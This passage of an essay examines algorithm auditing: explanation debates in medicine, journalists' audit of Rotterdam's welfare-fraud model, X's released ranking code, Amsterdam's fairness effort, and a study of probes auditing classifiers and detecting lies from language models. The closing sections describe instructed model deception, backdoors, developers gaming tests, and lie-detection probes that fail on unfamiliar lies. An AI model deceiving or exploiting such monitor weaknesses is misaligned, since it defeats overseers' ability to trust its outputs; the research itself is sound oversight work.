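His approach works less well for finding out what a model has learned. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that scores borrowers by the quality of their clothes. The correlation with income may be strong, but good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so he says that reviewers should reject the model. They could easily do so if clothing were listed as an input. If the model used photographs of borrowers as input, the design documents would mention only photographs, just as A's documents would not mention rulers.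 The reviewers would have to test or inspect the model to discover that clothes mattered.

### The dispute over explanations in medicine

In *Transparent AI*, a commentary published alongside Durán and Jongsma's article, Mishra (2021) welcomes their focus on reliability but says that they conflate different types of opacity and so underestimate some transparency methods. He asks why transparency would not be enough to overcome opacity if they mean the mismatch that Burrell described.

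Whether P can reduce A's opacity depends on how opacity is defined. For Humphreys, one unknown relevant element is enough to make a process opaque, so P would almost never remove A's opacity. For Burrell, A is opaque because it does not work in terms that people reason with, so a faithful P that uses size, shape and colour would reduce its opacity. Durán and Jongsma set out to discuss the mismatch Burrell describes, but they argue from the impossibility of surveying, which fits Humphreys's definition better.

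Pierce and colleagues accept that P shifts the question of opacity from one algorithm to another, but they think this matters less for today's patients than for future ones. An accurate recommendation is usually enough to justify treatment now, much as citrus fruit protected sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why. Explanations are valuable mainly because they improve medical knowledge, and therefore later care.

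Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations more directly, mostly against critics who say these explanations lack fidelity. Boris Babic and coauthors, for example, call such explanations "fool's gold" that gives users only a false sense of understanding. In reply, Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues on finding lung lesions in chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who used the black box alone. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found in another study that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

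These results are hard to reconcile with step 5. If an explanation gave people no genuine reason to believe anything about A, it is unclear why it would help them judge when to trust A. In the radiology study, though, the maps may have improved diagnoses just by drawing the radiologists' attention to the right part of the X-ray, without teaching them anything about the model. Wang and Yin's result is better evidence of understanding, because their participants had to predict what the model would do.

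In other studies that Hatherley and colleagues cite, however, explanations sometimes made users more inclined to defer to the machine, and some teams performed worse with explanations than without them. In one study, users reported similar levels of trust whether the explanations were genuine or had no content. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an explanation will help its staff, and would have to measure whether it does. Hatherley and colleagues do not claim that explanations solve the whole problem, and they reject the search for a "silver bullet". They also point out that human experts' explanations often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements. That is a fair reply to anyone who would ban imperfect explanations, but it doesn't make A any less opaque.

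A physician may also want to understand why a diagnosis is correct, and even a perfectly faithful P would not supply, for example, a medical reason to believe that a skin lesion is a melanoma. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that this kind of understanding better serves many of the goals people pursue through transparency.

### What Durán and Jongsma concede

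Late in their article, Durán and Jongsma describe transparency as the right type of indicator to contribute to an algorithm's reliability, and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing it. Yet they write in their abstract that computational reliabilism, their view that people may believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, "does not require transparency".

These statements are hard to reconcile with the regress. If transparency is necessary and the regress makes it impossible, nobody could establish that any black box is reliable, including the medical systems that Durán and Jongsma want physicians to be able to trust. If P can contribute to the case for A's reliability, then P gives the auditor a genuine reason, and step 5 is false.

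In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) present their approach as an alternative to transparency that avoids its limitations, including what they now call the "algorithm regress". This counts against reading them as saying only that transparency is useful. They also say that trust comes in degrees, depending on which indicators support it, and that others may add new indicators to their list. A predictor that had passed tests of its fidelity to A would be a natural addition. The auditor would trust P because it reliably matches A, which is the same kind of reason that Durán and Jongsma offer for trusting A. Step 3 therefore holds P to a stricter standard than they apply to the classifier itself.

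Fidelity tests need justification too, as they could reply, but so does any evidence that A is reliable. Someone can always ask why she should trust the biopsies or the people who recorded them. Morandín (2026) discusses opaque AI in terms of Agrippa's trilemma, the ancient problem that a chain of reasons must go on forever, run in a circle or stop at something without support. Morandín answers that justification in AI has to be accountable and open to correction within a wider social and technical system, but does not presuppose total transparency. If this kind of justification is good enough for a record of correct diagnoses, it should also be good enough for a record of P's agreement with A.

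Durán has since become more critical of transparency. His lecture slides, *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, reproduce the opening of a paper in which he argues that transparency fails to justify belief in an algorithm's output and "should be abandoned as an epistemology of algorithms". One of his two objections is a "transparency regress". But the same slides list sources of evidence for reliability, including background knowledge such as "knowledge of the learned weights". In an example from forensic science, Durán also lists code reviews.

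## What each level of disclosure revealed about Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model, which the city had built with the consulting firm Accenture, gave each person a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in a typical year. Some only had to send in documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained almost all of the model's technical materials and published its findings with WIRED in March 2023.

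The reporters received the materials in stages over nearly two years, so it is possible to see what they gained from each stage. They had sent more than a hundred public records requests across Europe, and at that point only Rotterdam had handed over a trained model.

### Documents, variables and code

Rotterdam answered the first request with the model's training code, a list of its input variables with their relative importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for the city's data scientists.

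The evaluations alone gave reason to doubt that the model was worth using. The city had found it only 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, some by honest mistake. If "50% more accurate" refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, the model would raise that share to about 32%, and about two in three people it selected would have broken no rule.

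The documents also included a ROC curve, which plots the share of real cases a model catches against the share of innocent people it flags. Rotterdam's curve was only slightly better than the diagonal line that guessing would produce. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed it for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her assessment is harsher than the city's own figure suggests, but both came from the documents and required no access to the model.

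The list of variables had 315 entries, including age, gender, about 20 measures of language and caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) also mentions the length of a person's last romantic relationship, whether they played sports and how often they had emailed the city. The list was enough to support a legal objection without any testing, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination to select people as high-risk on the basis of language. But the list doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the score. Even knowing that age was nearly three times as important as the next variable, a reader could not tell whether the model gave higher scores to younger or older people.

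The code contained a script for checking whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. An auditor with only the code might have concluded that Rotterdam had tested its model for bias. But the handbook didn't mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

At this stage, Lighthouse Reports called its work a partial audit in *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. The newsroom could assess matters such as data quality and accuracy, but could not yet say how the model scored different groups.

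### The file that calculates the scores

The reporters searched the code and found that it lacked the trained model. They had the procedure that produced Rotterdam's scoring rule but not the rule itself, just as the perceptron's program text does not include its weights.

The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes the reporters' year-long effort to get the file. Rotterdam argued that fraudsters could use the model to avoid detection. The reporters replied that most of the characteristics it used were difficult or impossible to change, including age, the most influential one. The city agreed at one point to supply synthetic data for training a similar model, and at another to let the reporters run tests on a computer in its basement, but it backed out both times. At an appeal hearing in September 2022, the chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days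 later, Rotterdam agreed to release the model.

The model was a *gradient boosting machine* consisting of 500 decision trees. Each tree asks up to nine questions about a person, such as "Is your gender female?", and assigns her a number that depends on the answers. Training adds the trees one after another, and each new tree tries to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. The model then combines the numbers:

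risk score = s(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₅₀₀)

Here v₁ is the number from the first tree, v₂ the number from the second, and so on. The function s converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

The whole model therefore contains at most 4,500 questions. Someone who spent ten seconds on each could work out one recipient's score by hand in 12.5 hours. A person could survey a single decision this way, but would learn little about how the model generally behaves. A word has the same effect in every email in Burrell's spam filter, but in Rotterdam's model a question about gender can follow one about children, so being a woman may raise one person's score more than another's. The reporters had to run the model on many people to find the usual effect of gender.

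### Changing one attribute at a time

Lighthouse ran two tests on the variables. The first, *statistical parity*, asks whether the model flags two groups at the same rate:

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

Lighthouse counted a person as flagged if her score was in the top 10%, the threshold in Rotterdam's own code. A difference between men's and women's flag rates would not prove that gender caused it, because the women in the data might also be younger or speak better Dutch. The second test, *controlled statistical parity*, therefore holds everything else constant. The reporters made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both so they could compare each person's two scores.

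Some variables cannot change on their own. For example, someone with two children must also count as a parent. By studying the code and the training data, the reporters found more than 130 such rules, and they changed linked variables together. The code was useful even for testing the model's outputs, because it helped them avoid test profiles with contradictory values.

| Comparison | People as they appear in the data | Only this attribute changed |
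|---|---|---|
| Parents' share of flagged people, relative to an even share | almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times, with one child |
| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | almost 0.02 |
| Chance of a flag without the Dutch language requirement, relative to people who had passed it | almost 2 times | more than 1.5 times |

Most of the difference for parents came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. The penalty for being a woman, by contrast, nearly doubled when the reporters held everything else constant, because women in the data had other characteristics that lowered their scores relative to men's. The reporters also repeated the tests on synthetic data that resembled the real records. In that data, the model flagged men slightly more often, although being a woman still raised a person's score. An auditor who had looked only at the flagging rates could have concluded that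 the model was biased against men.

Changing only age moved the average score between 0.45 and 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. People with poor Dutch on all the relevant variables were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with strong Dutch. But the model flagged Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, less often than average.

The reporters could not test every combination of attributes. The 315 variables form 49,455 pairs and more than five million groups of three, before counting the different values each variable can take. They therefore built profiles from the single-variable results and from interviews with people whom the city had investigated. When they gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man. Some of the resulting records may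 describe people the model would rarely score in practice, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

Most of the tests were behavioural audits, although Lighthouse describes the work as taking the model apart "from the inside out". The city could have allowed such tests without releasing the file. With the file, the reporters could run as many as they wanted and did not have to trust the city to report the scores correctly.

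### The training data and the missing labels

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent histograms of each variable instead. The reporters found the individual records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes, in the source code of the file containing the histograms. The city later said this should not have happened.

The reporters could have run their experiment without these records, according to the Pulitzer Center account, but the records revealed a problem that the scores could not. Only 52 people in the data, or 0.4%, were under 27. Lighthouse calculates that a representative dataset would have had about 880, or 6.93%. Age was the model's most important variable and younger people got higher scores because of it, so age raised scores most for a group that the data barely covered.

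Internal documents showed that around half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. Some cases came from random checks, but others from anonymous tips or investigations of particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. This mix of sources could teach the model false associations. For example, if tips uncovered more fraud than other methods and more often concerned women, the model might associate women with fraud because of how the city had found its cases.

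Lighthouse never received the labels that recorded which individuals had broken a rule. Without them, it could not compare the model's error rates for men and women, or check whether groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. The reporters could show that changing a woman's record to a man's usually lowered the score, but not that the model wrongly selected women more often than men. Even the labels might not have settled this, since officials can record more fraud in a group just because they investigate it more.

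### The city's response

Accenture had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" from its fraud-prediction technology, and a Rotterdam alderman had said in an interview that there was no bias in the model's input or output. After seeing the results, the city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. This may conflict with its admission that it never used the bias script, unless it ran other tests. The city had changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It also concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands have poor literacy too. It said it was working on a new model with "maximum transparency", but declined to share details.

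Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and Lighthouse examined only the version from 2020 and 2021. About 70% of the variables were the same as in 2017 and 2018, so earlier versions may have had similar problems. But someone flagged in 2018 could not use these results to show how the model had treated her.

Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that the public had to wait six years after the model's introduction for a full picture of how it worked. People elsewhere often learn much less. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American nonprofit, obtained contracts requiring the vendor of Fraudcaster, a fraud-detection product, to run validation tests. When it asked for the results, agencies resisted or said they were confidential. In Rotterdam, similar documents had been enough to raise serious doubts about the model's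 accuracy.

### What X's published code leaves out

X, formerly Twitter, has published far more code than most companies, but readers of that code have faced much the same problem as the reporters did before they got Rotterdam's model. Twitter released the code for its recommendation algorithm on 31 March 2023, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The release included code for training the models that rank posts, but not the trained models or the user data behind them, which Narayanan says Twitter could not publish without violating users' privacy. So nobody outside the company could run the system to find out why it had recommended a particular post.

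Narayanan thought the most important disclosure was the formula for weighing different kinds of engagement. The system multiplies the estimated probability that the user will take each action by that action's weight, then adds up the results. Twitter changed the weights often and kept them outside the code, so it had to publish them separately. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports the values that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found on the day of the release. A like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author responded to counted as much as 75.

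Suppose the models estimate that a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of retweeting it, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of replying and getting a response from the author. The score is:

(0.5 × 0.10) + (1 × 0.02) + (27 × 0.01) + (75 × 0.001) = 0.415

Almost two thirds of this score comes from the 1% chance of a reply, so a reader of the formula could conclude that the system strongly favoured posts likely to attract replies. But if the estimated chance of a reply were 2%, the score would be 0.685, and the post might appear much higher in the feed. The estimates came from the missing models, so the reader could not predict the order of anyone's feed.

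The code showed that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned against concluding that these posts reached two to four times as many people. The effect on reach depends on how users respond to the posts and how the system then reacts, so the real increase could be smaller or larger.

On 20 January 2026, X published code for a new system that ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. X (2026) called the code "example code" and said that it had adapted the network's design from Grok-1, a language model. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised an update every four weeks, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. On 15 May, X (2026) released a version that people could run from start to finish, along with a small trained model.

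The published model is a small snapshot that was trained on the same user activity as the production system, which is larger and continues to train. The release also included about 537,000 sports-post identifiers for demonstrations, but not the production weights or the engagement records used to train them.

An auditor could use the small model to run tests like those in Rotterdam, such as changing one item in a user's history and seeing whether the ranking changed. The results would apply to X's actual feed only if the small model behaved like the production model. The small model therefore has the same problem as the interpretable predictor in Durán and Jongsma's argument, and outsiders cannot measure how closely it matches the production model without access to both.

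Musk has been accused of increasing the reach of his own posts and those of accounts close to his views. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts that publishing part of the code will provide clarity. A rule in the code that favoured Musk's account would support the accusation, but the absence of one would not disprove it, because the preference could be in the trained weights, in separate settings or in code that X hasn't published.

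### Whether accountability requires the source code

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. X's releases and the first stage of the Rotterdam investigation support the claim that it isn't sufficient.

Kroll and his co-authors use techniques from cryptography to show that it isn't necessary. Before scoring anyone, a city could publish a *commitment* to its model, which, like a sealed envelope, hides the contents but prevents the city from changing them later. For each score, the city could then provide a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the score came from the committed model and the person's data without revealing either. A court could check that the city had applied the same rule to everyone, and fraudsters would learn nothing about how to avoid detection.

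These techniques would have answered Rotterdam's objection to disclosure, but on their own they would not have exposed the bias. They could have proved that the city applied its model consistently, even though the model gave women higher scores. A proof that the model treated men and women alike would require someone to define equal treatment first and then demand the proof.

The Rotterdam case partly supports the claim that source code isn't necessary. The reporters needed the model file, not the code, to measure the effect of gender. But the code revealed that the city had a bias test, which led to the discovery that nobody had used it. The unused test doesn't explain how the model scores people, but it matters a great deal for deciding who was responsible.

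### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam was much more open than Rotterdam. When Lighthouse Reports requested documents about a similar model in January 2023, the city complied immediately. Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city designed the model to be fair and easy to understand. The model used 15 variables, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background. It was an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so people can see how much each one affected a score.

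The model was designed to select welfare applications for further investigation. The city first tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones.

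These comparisons depend on how one measures wrongful flags. Lighthouse's figures for the original model amount to the following for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

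The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants by the first percentage and worse for Dutch applicants by the second. Amsterdam chose the first because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse points out that making one measure more equal will make others less equal if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation.

The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for applications that did not deserve investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group, so the correction had worked by the city's chosen measure. On another measure of wrongful flags, full-time parents did worse relative to other applicants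 than they had before.

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the model on all incoming applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers selected. The city shelved the pilot in November. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) says that some biases remained after the revision, but the bias by nationality had in fact reversed.

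The favourable test therefore failed to predict how the model would behave in use. The model probably prompted the extra investigations because its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months.

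The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the city ran Lighthouse's tests itself for privacy reasons, returned only totals, and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. If the figures are roughly right, a model that people could read and that had passed a fairness test still treated applicants unequally, and the city found out because it kept checking the results during the pilot.

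### Why a defect is easier to establish than its absence

Auditors can prove that a model has a defect with one confirmed example, but they need evidence about every relevant case to rule defects out. Lighthouse needed only one controlled comparison to show that gender affected Rotterdam's scores. Lighthouse would have had to check millions of combinations of attributes, several definitions of fairness and future applicants to show that the model had no unfair effects. Amsterdam's favourable result covered one definition of fairness, one kind of difference between applicants and one past year.

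A favourable audit result can be even weaker evidence if the system's owner limits what auditors examine. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) discusses HireVue, a company that screens job candidates. HireVue hired an independent firm that found no bias, but the audit did not cover the company's most controversial features, including facial analysis.

Audits can still justify trust in a narrow claim. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial software that classifies faces by gender, found that the software was less accurate for darker-skinned women. Researchers tested the same systems again two years later and found no significant differences in accuracy by gender or skin colour, which is good evidence that the companies had largely fixed the known problem. But the researchers warned that passing an audit does not make a system good, and critics had already argued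 that more accurate face recognition could make police surveillance worse.

People can also dispute whether an audit has found a defect. ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, but the argument continued because people disagreed about which definition of fairness to use. Amsterdam's figures allow the same disagreement. Rotterdam's figures were harder to dismiss because Dutch equal-treatment law prohibits gender discrimination and the city accepted the findings.

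Audits therefore support distrust more firmly than trust, at least when they test only a sample of cases. A city can reasonably withdraw a model over one serious defect, but it needs more than one passed test to justify adopting one.

Inspecting a model's contents can sometimes prove that a specific defect is absent, as Burrell did by checking a model's weight for "Nigeria". An auditor could similarly search a file of decision trees for questions about nationality. But this rules out only direct use of that variable. Amsterdam's model had no variable for gender, yet in the pilot it wrongly flagged women more often than men.

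## An experiment that varied what the auditor could see

Rotterdam eventually gave Lighthouse Reports its model file, while Amsterdam ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned only totals. Nobody can repeat those investigations with more or less access to see what would have changed, so the argument about access has mostly relied on principle and professional experience. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that sending a system inputs and studying its outputs isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company does this kind of work, disagreed the next month in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe.

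### Whether an auditor needs to know why

Casper and colleagues point out that AI systems accept far more inputs than anyone could try. The auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss failures that only unusual inputs cause, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular signal. O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, she collects all the historical data she can get, from the company or through a regulator, and looks at how the system treated real people.

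O'Neil's method works well for a credit model if its next applicants resemble the previous ones. It can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. Amsterdam's model passed a fairness test on a past year's applications, but its bias reversed in the pilot. The method also needs more access than the term "black box" suggests, because someone who can only send queries has no record of how the system treated everyone else.

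Casper and colleagues also complain that a black-box auditor can't study a system's components separately and learns little about how to repair it. O'Neil accepts both points but doesn't consider these limits flaws. In her view, an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and engineers should find out where. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones they could fix.

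They disagree more seriously about systems that pass for the wrong reasons. According to Casper and colleagues, a system can pass simple tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. O'Neil doesn't mind how the system reasons as long as it consistently passes a set of tests. But it is hard to know whether a system will keep passing. A skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs might pass at one hospital and fail at the next.

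O'Neil says that trying to understand an algorithm is a misleading and unattainable goal, so she would probably agree with Durán and Jongsma that audits don't remove opacity. She still thinks audits are worthwhile because they show whether a system harms people.

Casper and colleagues want more than this, because an auditor can't guarantee anything about a black box from a limited number of queries without further assumptions. They give the example of a language model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and check whether the answers look biased. An auditor with access to the activations, the intermediate values inside the network, could train a classifier to predict from them whether the user had said they were conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, it would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor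 its answers to the user's politics.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs and ask when more is necessary. They say that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is true only if the auditor receives the system's real outputs.

### What a plot of inputs and outputs can hide

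An auditor who can't see inside a system can still try to explain it with *model-agnostic* methods, which work on any model because they use only inputs and outputs. A popular one is the partial dependence plot. To find the effect of age, the auditor sets everyone's age to the same value v, leaves the rest of each record alone and averages the scores:

average score at v = [f(v, u₁) + f(v, u₂) + … + f(v, uₙ)] / n

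Here f is the model and u₁ is everything in the first person's record except age. She repeats this for other ages and plots the averages. Lighthouse did much the same when it changed only age in Rotterdam's data.

The average can hide large effects. Suppose raising the age from 30 to 60 adds 0.2 to the scores of 50 homeowners and takes 0.2 from the scores of 50 tenants. The plot would be flat between those ages, although age changes everyone's score. An individual conditional expectation plot avoids this by drawing a separate line for each person.

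However, both plots may use the kind of contradictory records that Lighthouse took care to avoid, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Casper and colleagues add that an adversary can exploit black-box explanation methods to produce misleading explanations for harmful decisions. In *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?*, Hansen (2023) therefore questions whether audits that rely on these methods are valid when the stakes are high and the parties have conflicting interests. This objection applies less to O'Neil's work, since she thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and compares outcomes instead.

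### Three tasks with different amounts of access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the effect of access directly. This is the same Cen who wrote with Alur. Instead of a human auditor, the researchers used a *probe*, a small neural network trained to read a property of another model from its outputs or activations. They varied the probe's size, how much of the model it could see and how many queries it could use.

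| | Measuring unfairness | Detecting false reports | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Access, from least to most | yes-or-no answer, raw score, three hidden layers | yes-or-no answer, raw score, three hidden layers | text of the reply, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
| Number of queries | between 4 and 100 for each estimate | up to 1,400 for each classifier | between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
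| Adjustable numbers in each part of the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

Each level of access added information to the one before, starting at the output and moving back towards the input. At each new level, the researchers froze the existing probe, trained a new part on the added information and combined the two. A probe with more access therefore kept everything the more restricted one had learned.

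They ran each combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times, using eight random versions of the audit and eight random starts of the probe for each version. Their contour charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data. An auditor should expect worse results from every combination, because she would have only one audit and couldn't choose the best run afterwards. Other charts show the averages.

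Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor can make up for missing access with more queries or a larger probe, and the answer was different for each task.

### Measuring a fairness gap

In the first task, the probe had to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups:

fairness gap = | share of group 1 who get a yes − share of group 2 who get a yes |

The statistical parity test checks for this difference in Rotterdam's model. The researchers trained the classifiers on artificial data and rewarded or penalised unequal treatment by varying amounts, so the gaps would cover a wide range.

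More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 with moderately large probes. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information and the auditor mainly has to see enough of them.

Ordinary statistics gives the same result. Suppose a classifier returns a yes for half of each group, and the auditor compares the two shares in her sample. With two people from each group, the standard error of her estimate is 0.5, which makes it almost useless. The standard error falls to 0.1 with 50 people from each group and 0.01 with 5,000, and looking at hidden layers can't replace those larger samples.

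This result strongly supports O'Neil on the kind of question she usually asks. If she has years of hiring decisions, she has far more than 100 cases, and she doesn't need the weights to compare how often men and women were hired.

The study also found that larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but this matters less for real audits, since an auditor who subtracts one percentage from another doesn't need a probe. With 100 queries, the main version of the probe had 5,450 input values, so the two smallest sizes shrank to a single neuron per layer and couldn't use the data properly.

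### Detecting answers that the developer has falsified

O'Neil's approach works only if the records are genuine. The second task tested whether a probe could detect if a developer had misreported a classifier's answer to a query.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random falsified answer than to a random genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the probe saw only the yes-or-no answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because nothing in a bare "yes" shows whether it belongs to the query.

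Access made much more difference here. AUROC rose by 0.08 when the probe got the raw score and by another 0.06 when it also got the last hidden layer, averaged over the numbers of queries and probe sizes. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer keeps information about the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, if the probe got more than the answers.

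These increases bring the average to only about 0.69, so even a probe with access to every layer often failed to spot a false report. The probe's position was also unusual, because it had access to internal values but no way to check the developer's account of where they came from. An auditor with her own copy of the model could run the query again and compare the answers. The cryptographic proofs that Kroll and his co-authors proposed in 2017 would solve the same problem without giving her the model. Goyal and colleagues note that a developer would find it harder to fake many layers of activations convincingly than to flip a single answer, though it may still be possible.

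The result also qualifies Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are faithful to how a system behaves. The claim holds if the auditor queries the system that the public uses. If the developer answers on the system's behalf, the auditor needs another check, such as asking people the system scored what decision they received.

### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used language models with 24 to 72 billion weights from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their replies came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest answers from language models. In the part used for training, a user asks whether a statement is true. A separate instruction, which the probe isn't given, tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

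Giving the probe access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The table compares these gains with the effect of giving the probe more examples.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts would therefore do slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

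The benefit of access also depended on the model. With only the text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Mistral was also the exception to the first-layer pattern, since access to deeper layers kept improving the score. A regulator who tested only Gemma might wrongly conclude that auditors of Mistral hardly need internal access.

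These figures support Casper and colleagues' argument, although seeing one layer gave the auditor most of the benefit of full access. But the figures all come from tests on lies of the same type as those in the training examples.

### A probe that fails on new types of lies

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining them, on three other types of lies. In the first, the user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing something it knows. In the second, the model is also given a harmful purpose and picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. In the third, called the convincing game, the model claims the opposite of its established self-description.

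When the auditor had full access and all the training data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar type of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. If the probe's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 5% of honest replies, the share of lies caught would fall from about 95% to about 15%.

The fall also varied widely around this average. For Llama, the probe's score fell by 0.18 on the convincing game, where the model may also have instructions to lie. It fell by 0.49 on the changed answers, to a score of 0.49, which is no better than guessing. The researchers think the probe may have partly learned to recognise the effects of being told to deceive. If so, it would be least useful against a model that deceives without instructions.

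More transcripts or more access sometimes made this worse. At every access level that included hidden layers, extra transcripts lowered the average AUROC on new types of lies by 0.015 to 0.028. Performance on these types was steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, while performance on the familiar type kept improving. On the changed answers, the probe did best with only the text and a summary of the word probabilities, and slightly worse when hidden layers were added. An auditor who tested the probe only on familiar lies would see her results improve while it got worse at detecting lies she hadn't anticipated.

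This is a measurable form of the displacement that Durán and Jongsma described, in which doubt about the auditor's instrument replaces doubt about the system. An auditor who uses one of these probes to find out whether a model lies can be only as confident in the answer as she is that the probe works on the lies this model would tell.

However, the remaining doubt varied with the type of lie. It was small for familiar lies, moderate for the convincing game and almost total for Llama's changed answers. The researchers learned this by testing the probe on labelled examples, without explaining how it works or building a second probe to interpret it. An auditor can therefore reduce the doubt for any type of lie that she can collect and label, but not for a type that nobody has recognised yet. Making the probe transparent wouldn't provide the missing examples.

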